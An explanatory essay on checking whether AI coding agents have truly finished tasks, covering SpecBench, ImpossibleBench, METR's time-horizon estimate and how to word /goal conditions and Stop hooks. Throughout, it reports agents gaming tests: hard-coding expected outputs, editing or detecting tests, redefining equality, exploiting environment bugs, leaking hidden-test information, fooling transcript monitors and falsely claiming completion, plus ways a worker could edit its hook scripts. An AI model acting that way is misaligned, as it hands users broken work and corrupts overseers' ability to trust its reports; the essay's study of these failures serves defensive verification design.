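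Such deliberate exploits were rare. The SQL database failure in the table is more typical. The agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and each part worked on its own. When a query combined them, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so an honest but imperfect program will usually have a gap too, as the genuine compiler did. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite similar visible scores, and lack of skill could explain much of that. The gap is better understood as the amount by which the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the cause, so a program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero.

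Test results can overstate how much of a task is done even when the agent hasn't cheated, as Claude's C Compiler shows. Opus 4.6 wrote this 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, and it passes the whole GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler failed about a sixth of the held-out tests, mostly because it accepted invalid code. For example, it compiled a call that passed three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite checks that correct programs run correctly, but according to Zhao and colleagues, it doesn't check that a compiler rejects incorrect ones. Nobody had tested whether this compiler did, so neither the agent nor its supervisor had a failing result to act on.

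### Tests that contradict the specification

SpecBench can't easily separate cheating from lack of skill. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test might pass only when the function returns 3. Another version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so no ordinary function can pass both.

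The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On 349 tasks based on real software issues, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one test had a wrong answer and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On 103 short programming problems, it cheated in 2.9% of cases when one test had a wrong answer.

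Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. In one case, GPT-5 redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to any text.

These rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution usually exists. They also depend on the instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% under the strictest one. The effect was much smaller on the software issues, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

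Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop helped more there. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and end the run, the cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These results support having verdicts such as Claude Code's "impossible" and Codex's "blocked". Without such a verdict, if the task is impossible, the loop keeps sending the worker back to a condition it can satisfy only by cheating.

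Those models date from 2025. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports more recent tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which the rate of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used different tasks from ImpossibleBench, so comparing the two sets of rates can't show how much any company has improved. But the rates do suggest that how often reward hacking happens can depend heavily on which model does the task.

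### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating can also make a model's capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR's estimate depends on how it counts the runs in which it caught Sol cheating, either by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a method the task ruled out. Under METR's usual rule, these runs count as failures, and the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. METR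 doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The estimates differ so much partly because the test suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results on those tasks can change the estimate a lot. The lower figure of 11.3 hours could also be wrong. It would be too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly, or too high if METR missed any cheating. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

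All three estimates come from the same runs. A completion judge that checks only whether the scoring program reported success would accept the runs behind the 270-hour figure. METR had to read how Sol got each result to decide whether it should count. METR (2026) had also tried to prevent the problem when it revised the suite in January, changing or removing tasks partly because some were easy to exploit.

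### Checking something the worker has not optimised for

These results seem to show several of the Goodhart mechanisms from the first section. The SQL database fits the regressional variant, because choosing the program with the best visible score also favours programs whose score overstates their quality. The lookup table fits the causal variant, because it raises the score without improving the compiler. It is probably also an extremal case, since a higher visible score may well have meant a better compiler among ordinary attempts, but not at 97%. Sol's cheating comes closest to the adversarial variant, but that variant requires a worker with its own goal, and METR's examples don't establish what Sol's goal was.

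A judge that is better at reading transcripts wouldn't help here, just as it wouldn't with the deleted login tests in the first section. A judge with tools can rerun the tests, but a lookup table will pass them again.

The judge has to check something else, such as the code. A judge that opens the file and asks whether it is a compiler can easily recognise a 2,900-line table of saved outputs. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark in which language-model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. But in ImpossibleBench, models that monitored the agents' transcripts caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the software issues, compared with 86% to 89% on the short problems. In one missed case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. The worker followed the test and called this backward compatibility,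 and the monitor accepted the explanation.

Asking the worker's own model to look for cheating has had mixed results. In their earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues sometimes showed the model its history of code changes and scores and asked whether it was exploiting the measure. When they asked after every improvement, reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of ten programming problems. The second set is small, and the model's answer only went into later prompts and couldn't block a result. Still, these results give little reason to expect that a worker will reliably catch its own shortcuts.

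New tests are a more direct check. If a program handles a share h of realistic cases correctly, the probability that it passes k new tests chosen at random from those cases is

hᵏ.

The SQL database (h = 0.35) had about a 4% chance of passing three held-out tests, so running three would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Claude's C Compiler (h = 0.833) had a 58% chance of passing three, and a judge would need 17 tests to bring that chance below 5%.

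The kind of test matters as well as the number. Claude's C Compiler passed more than 97% of the held-out tests that combined features in valid programs. At that rate, 17 more tests of that kind would all pass about 60% of the time, while a handful of tests with invalid code would probably have exposed the compiler's weakness. A judge with tools could write such tests after the worker stops, though a judge that uses the same model as the worker may overlook the same cases the worker did.

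Showing the worker more of the tests is a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. More visible tests help when the worker could do the job but had no indication of what was missing, but they also give it more to optimise for.

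Hiding every test in ImpossibleBench reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents then did worse on the original tasks, which can be solved without cheating. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code that recognised a particular test. SpecBench's arrangement seems a better compromise for a completion loop, because the worker has visible tests to guide it and the judge has others that the worker has never seen.

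In a loop like /goal, if the judge names the failed held-out test in its reason, the worker can fix that one case, and the test no longer provides independent evidence. The judge could instead describe the problem in general terms, such as "queries that combine a join with grouping fail", and keep some tests for a final check. The worker then gets less help with each attempt and may need more turns.

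Keeping the test files out of the worker's folder may not be enough either. In METR's evaluation, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about hidden tests. Anyone who runs a worker's program alongside held-out tests therefore has to isolate the program from the tests and limit what information the worker gets back.

Some work has no held-out test that a program could run, so a person has to assess the result. METR's November 2026 update to its time-horizon work included such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of them was to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

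## Rewriting one condition so that the output can demonstrate it

A user who can't write held-out tests can still choose the wording of the completion condition, and the wording determines what evidence the worker has to show. Anthropic advises users of /goal to write the condition "as something Claude's own output can demonstrate" and to include three parts. The condition should name one measurable end state, such as a test result, a file count or an empty queue. It should state the check that proves it, such as "npm test exits 0" for a JavaScript project's tests. It should also list anything that must not change, as in "no other test file is modified".

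OpenAI's guide for Codex recommends specifying the same three things, which it calls the outcome, verification surface and constraints. It adds the files and tools the worker may use, a rule for choosing what to try next, and a point at which a blocked worker should stop and report. The last addition lets the worker report that it can't complete a task, an option that reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench.

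In OpenAI's example, "Improve performance" becomes a goal to bring p95 latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) below 120 ms on the checkout benchmark while the correctness tests still pass. A judge could accept a drop from 180 to 135 ms as "improved performance", but it clearly doesn't meet the new goal. OpenAI also warns against goals that are too narrow. "Fix the failing checkout test" may lead the worker to look in the wrong place if the fault is in a package the checkout code depends on.

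Neither company gives measurements of how much this wording helps. Working through one example shows which errors it should prevent and which it can't.

### From "the login module works" to a checkable condition

Suppose the user wants the delivered code to pass the forty tests that were in test/auth at the start. The wording of the condition changes below, so a false accept here means a verdict of "met" when the code does not pass all forty, even if the condition as worded holds.

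The user first writes "the login module works". The judge has to decide what "works" means, and almost any good sign will meet the condition, including a successful build, a single login or the worker's own assurance. A strict judge could also reject finished work because nobody had tested password-reset emails, which the user never meant to include.

Naming the test command fixes the meaning:

> `npm test -- test/auth` passes.

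The worker can no longer satisfy the condition by running twelve tests from one file or by logging in once by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the command before the worker encounters a failure, because a worker that chooses it afterwards can pick one that passes. The worker can still write that the command passed without running it. The new wording can also cause a false reject if the worker runs the project's whole test suite, which includes the forty login tests, because a judge that applies the condition literally may not accept a different command.

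The next version requires the result itself:

> The tool output of `npm test -- test/auth` shows exit code 0 and 40 tests passed.

This should stop the judge from accepting a bare claim. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its rules for labelling agent runs. A test run, a query to a running service or a deliberate look at the finished file counts as verification, but a statement such as "looks correct" does not. The test count guards against the empty test run described earlier, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns about.

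The judge could still accept forty passes from a test run before the last edit, or from tests the worker has weakened. It could now reject good work because the test program ran in quiet mode or Claude Code shortened the output. Many test programs don't print their exit code, so the worker has to display it with another command. If the worker adds a useful forty-first test, "40 tests passed" is no longer literally true, so "at least 40 passed, with none failed or skipped" is safer.

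To rule out old results, the user adds a requirement about order:

> The worker ran this command after its last change to any source or test file.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives some idea of how often this matters. A reviewer checked whether relevant validation after the final source change supported each agent's claim that its work was verified. The claim lacked that support in 22 of 510 runs (about 4%) with one version of the agent system and 32 of 510 (about 6%) with another. The share with out-of-date results could be lower, because some of those runs may have had no relevant test at all. The counts are also rough because the reviewer was a single AI assistant that could see the overall results.

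The judge still can't see changes that an automatic formatter or a colleague makes to the code after the test run. The condition's wording also affects how often the judge rejects finished work. Requiring a test run "after the last edit" would make the worker repeat the tests after correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation, so the condition mentions only source and test files. Even so, every repeat takes time and gives an unreliable test another chance to fail.

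Finally, the user protects the tests:

> A `git diff` against the starting commit lists no changed file under test/.

Git is a program that records successive versions of a project, and each saved version is a commit. The diff shows what has changed since the starting commit, so a judge can reject a run in which the worker deleted or weakened a failing test. The command has to include the starting commit, because a plain `git diff` omits anything the worker has already committed. Even then, the diff omits new files that Git isn't yet tracking. Anthropic's example "git status is clean" doesn't protect the tests, because it holds as soon as the worker commits its changes, whatever they are.

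Some false accepts are still possible. The worker can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or change something outside test/ that the tests rely on, such as a shared helper or the test program's settings. Saying more about the visible tests in the condition won't catch this, but held-out tests, or a reader who examines the whole diff, can catch much of it.

The ban on changing tests also causes the most serious false reject, because many tasks require new tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, which edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected from tasks that asked for new tests. A judge enforcing the ban would have rejected about 88% of the 504 steps. The study used a narrower screen for tampering, which checked for assertions (lines that state the expected result) removed from existing tests, added markers that skip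 a test, and cases where the agent's version passed while the original tests failed. It found 101 removed assertion lines and no instances of the other two.

A condition for such a task could therefore allow new test files and require the original forty tests to pass unchanged. The new tests are weaker evidence than the originals. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of coding agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks often make tests faster and more reliable, but a login test that replaces the password database with a mock can't show that the real database works.

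An existing test may also be wrong. If it contradicts the written specification, an honest worker can't satisfy the rewritten condition, and the ban on editing tests increases the incentive to hard-code answers. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to look for these conflicts before the worker starts. A model turns the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and a proof-checking program then determines whether the specification and the tests can both hold. On real software issues with deliberately corrupted tests, the method detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and formally proved up to 51.1%. Most users won't set this up for a login page, but they can tell the worker to stop and report any test that appears wrong.

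### Why a visible run is better evidence than a claim

Bayes' theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change the judge's opinion. If e is the evidence, the probability that the work is done is

P(done | e) = P(e | done) × P(done) / [P(e | done) × P(done) + P(e | not done) × P(not done)].

The following figures are invented. Suppose that when the worker stops, the work is done 70% of the time. The worker claims success in 95% of finished cases and 60% of unfinished ones. After reading a bare claim, the judge should put the probability that the work is done at

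0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79.

Now suppose a passing run of the named tests appears in 98% of finished cases but only 3% of unfinished ones. After seeing one, the judge should raise the probability to

0.70 × 0.98 / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.03) ≈ 0.99.

A judge would be wrong about one time in five if it accepted every bare claim, and about one time in 77 if it accepted every visible passing run.

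Nearly all of the improvement comes from the unfinished cases. Finished workers produce both kinds of evidence almost every time, so the difference between 95% and 98% hardly matters. For unfinished workers the rate drops from 60% to 3%, because a worker can write "all tests pass" in any state but usually can't make forty tests pass without repairing the code. Even if only 80% of finished workers displayed a passing run, seeing one would raise the probability that the task is done to about 0.98. That probability would fall further, to 0.88, if 30% of unfinished workers could get a passing run by weakening the tests. The diff requirement makes weakening them harder.

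The same figures show why a judge should usually believe a worker that admits it hasn't finished. Workers make no claim of success in 5% of finished cases and 40% of unfinished ones, so the absence of a claim lowers the probability that the task is finished from 0.70 to about 0.23. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents built and improved other agents, found a similar asymmetry when it compared the builders' final reports with records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

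### A space shooter that passed every check

MPT Solutions' *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* argues that better wording can't solve the problem. Its main case comes from another writer's guide to /goal. An agent had to build a space shooter and produced a 960-by-540-pixel canvas containing a triangle, a dot and three pixels of starfield. The game passed every automated check, but nobody would want to play it.

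The guide's remedy was a short condition that pointed to a longer document describing a good game. The agent then built three games in different styles, with a visual check for each. The check for the 1970s version, for example, confirmed that the game drew only strokes and lines. But the program that took screenshots of the modern version couldn't draw text, so the screenshots left out any on-screen text, such as a score. The visual check still passed because its instructions didn't mention that text.

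According to MPT Solutions, a longer specification repeats the original failure, because it adds more things to measure but the worker can still neglect whatever the user forgot to include. The judge can't catch the omission because it reads a transcript and never runs the game. The user then has to review the finished work as carefully as a colleague's code, which uses up much of the time the loop saved.

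The objection is right that no condition covers everything, and it is right about the first game. A judge can correctly report that every check passed without telling the user whether the game is fun. The second case is weaker evidence because, although the check had a gap, the worker hadn't exploited it and the text did appear when the game ran in a browser.

An incomplete condition can still prevent common failures. Each addition to the login condition removed a way for the agent to stop early with broken code, though some ways remained. Users also spend less time reviewing the result if the judge has already sent back runs with no test output or with deleted tests.

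MPT Solutions also recommends two alternatives that have the weakness it finds in /goal. The first is a loop in which code does the verification. MPT Solutions argues that a missing check then shows up as a test that doesn't run or an assertion that doesn't compile. But a check that nobody wrote can't fail to run or compile, and the check that overlooked the missing text was written in code. The second is to use /goal only where the goal and the measure are the same, as with passing tests. Users rarely want passing tests except as a sign that the software works, though, and the programs in SpecBench show how far passing tests and working software can differ.

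So the objection applies to every automated check, including those that don't use a language model. It's a good reason to inspect important results and to have a person judge conditions that depend on taste, but it doesn't show that "the login module works" is as good a condition as the rewritten one.

### Quality, taste and absence

Some aims, such as code quality, lose their meaning when the user makes them measurable. OpenAI advises against goals such as "Make this better", and considers "Refactor this code" weak unless the user defines the end state, tests and constraints. Anthropic gives the example of splitting a large file into focused modules until each is under a size budget. A command can measure each module's size but not its focus, so a worker could meet the budget by cutting the file at arbitrary lines. The user can still set a budget, but has to read the modules to check whether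 the split makes sense.

Taste is easier to check against an existing example. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests a migration in which every screen must look exactly the same afterwards, with the worker using a browser tool to compare the new screens with the old ones. For a new game, OpenAI suggests that "done" might mean the app builds, launches and matches a reference or the expected behaviour. The triangle and dot probably built and launched, so the usefulness of this condition depends on how good the reference is. Without a reference, the user can leave quality out of the condition and ask for evidence that helps a person judge it, such as screenshots of five named scenes.

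Claims that something is absent are also difficult to verify, unless one search can settle them. "No file under src/ contains the name oldLogin" can be settled this way because it is about specific text in a known place. The worker should show the number of files searched, because a search in a mistyped folder also finds nothing. "The login module has no security holes" is harder to verify, because a search that finds no holes looks much the same whether none exist or the worker missed them.

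Suppose, again with invented figures, that the module is secure with probability 0.70 and that a review finds an existing hole half the time. If the review finds nothing, the probability rises only to

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50) ≈ 0.82.

Three independent reviews that found nothing would raise it to about 0.95, but three reviews by the same model wouldn't be independent. Random tests aren't conclusive either. A module that fails on 1% of inputs would still pass 300 random tests about 5% of the time, and an attacker needs only one input that works.

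The user can require a search for something instead of requiring its absence. For example, the condition could require the worker to open each of the module's thirty files, record what it checked in each, and list anything it couldn't determine. A judge can compare that record with the tool calls to check whether the worker carried out the search, but the user still has to decide whether it was thorough enough. The report that OpenAI required in its finance-paper example served a similar purpose.

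### When to let a script decide

After the rewrite, a program could check every part of the login condition. Anthropic's *Best practices* lists several ways to enforce a check, including a request in the prompt, a /goal condition, a Stop hook that runs a script, and a second model that tries to refute the result. The Stop hook is the best choice when commands can test the whole condition and the user will need the check repeatedly.

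*Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of ways to stop coding agents that keep working after they have finished, provides some evidence that a simple rule can do as well as a model. In one agent program, a rule that counted passing tests cut costs by 54.2% and lowered performance by 2.8 points. A fresh copy of the agent's model, which was given the issue, the code change and the passing test's output, cut costs by 32.5% and lowered performance by 2.3 points. The agent itself was worse at recognising when to stop. When asked after its first passing test whether it would submit now, it answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although 61–72% of the changes it chose to keep working on already passed the hidden tests. The study was about stopping sooner, so it doesn't show which method would catch more unfinished work in a /goal loop.

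Many test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, but according to Anthropic, a Stop hook normally blocks the worker from stopping only on code 2. With most other codes, Claude Code reports an error and lets the worker stop. A user who enters the test command itself as the hook may therefore let the worker stop when tests fail. The script has to turn any test failure into exit code 2 and write the reason to the error output, which Claude Code passes to the worker. Command hooks also have a default time limit of ten minutes, so a slower test suite needs a higher limit.

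The script should check the count as well as the exit code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests also requiring a results file, because a wrapper script can exit successfully after skipping the tests. The script should delete any old results file before it starts, or it may read results from an earlier run. It can detect changes to the tests by comparing test/ with the starting commit. Anthropic describes hooks that block edits to chosen files, but a hook that runs only on the editing tools misses changes made by shell commands. Comparing the files at the end of the turn catches those changes too.

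Even this gate can fail. The cap of eight continuations mentioned earlier applies to it, and the worker may be able to edit the script or the settings that activate it. Claude Code normally applies settings changes while it is running, though Anthropic offers another hook that can block most of them from taking effect. A simpler precaution is to keep the script outside the folders the worker can write to.

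A Stop hook in a settings file also runs in every session the file covers, so a slow test suite would delay even the answer to a simple question. For a single job, a /goal condition takes less effort. If the worker keeps a task list, a TaskCompleted hook can run the tests when the worker marks a task complete instead of at the end of every turn.

A language model judge can still catch things that a script misses, such as by reading the diff and noticing that the login code contains the forty expected answers. Anthropic also offers a research reviewer that checks claims against the record without repeating the analysis. It can flag an approved step that the worker skipped or a conclusion that the method doesn't support, but it doesn't assess whether the method suited the research question.

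The judge's instructions need as much care as the condition. A prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs a judge with tools to work out the expected answer from the specification instead of reusing the worker's logic. Before accepting the work, the judge must consider whether a wrong answer could also pass its check and whether it has repeated the worker's mistake. But Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing all of them leads to needless code and tests for cases that can't happen. In a completion loop these reports become false rejects, so the prompt should limit objections to correctness and the stated requirements.

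If a hook script runs the tests, the /goal condition shouldn't also require visible test output. A successful hook adds nothing to the conversation, so the judge would reject finished work until the worker ran the tests again.

When a user combines a script with /goal, the judge could return "met" while the script reports a failed test, because /goal is itself a Stop hook and Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel. Anthropic doesn't describe this case, but a "met" verdict normally clears the goal. The worker would then fix the code to pass the script's tests, and the judge might never review those last changes. A user who relies on the judge's review should set the goal again after the tests pass.
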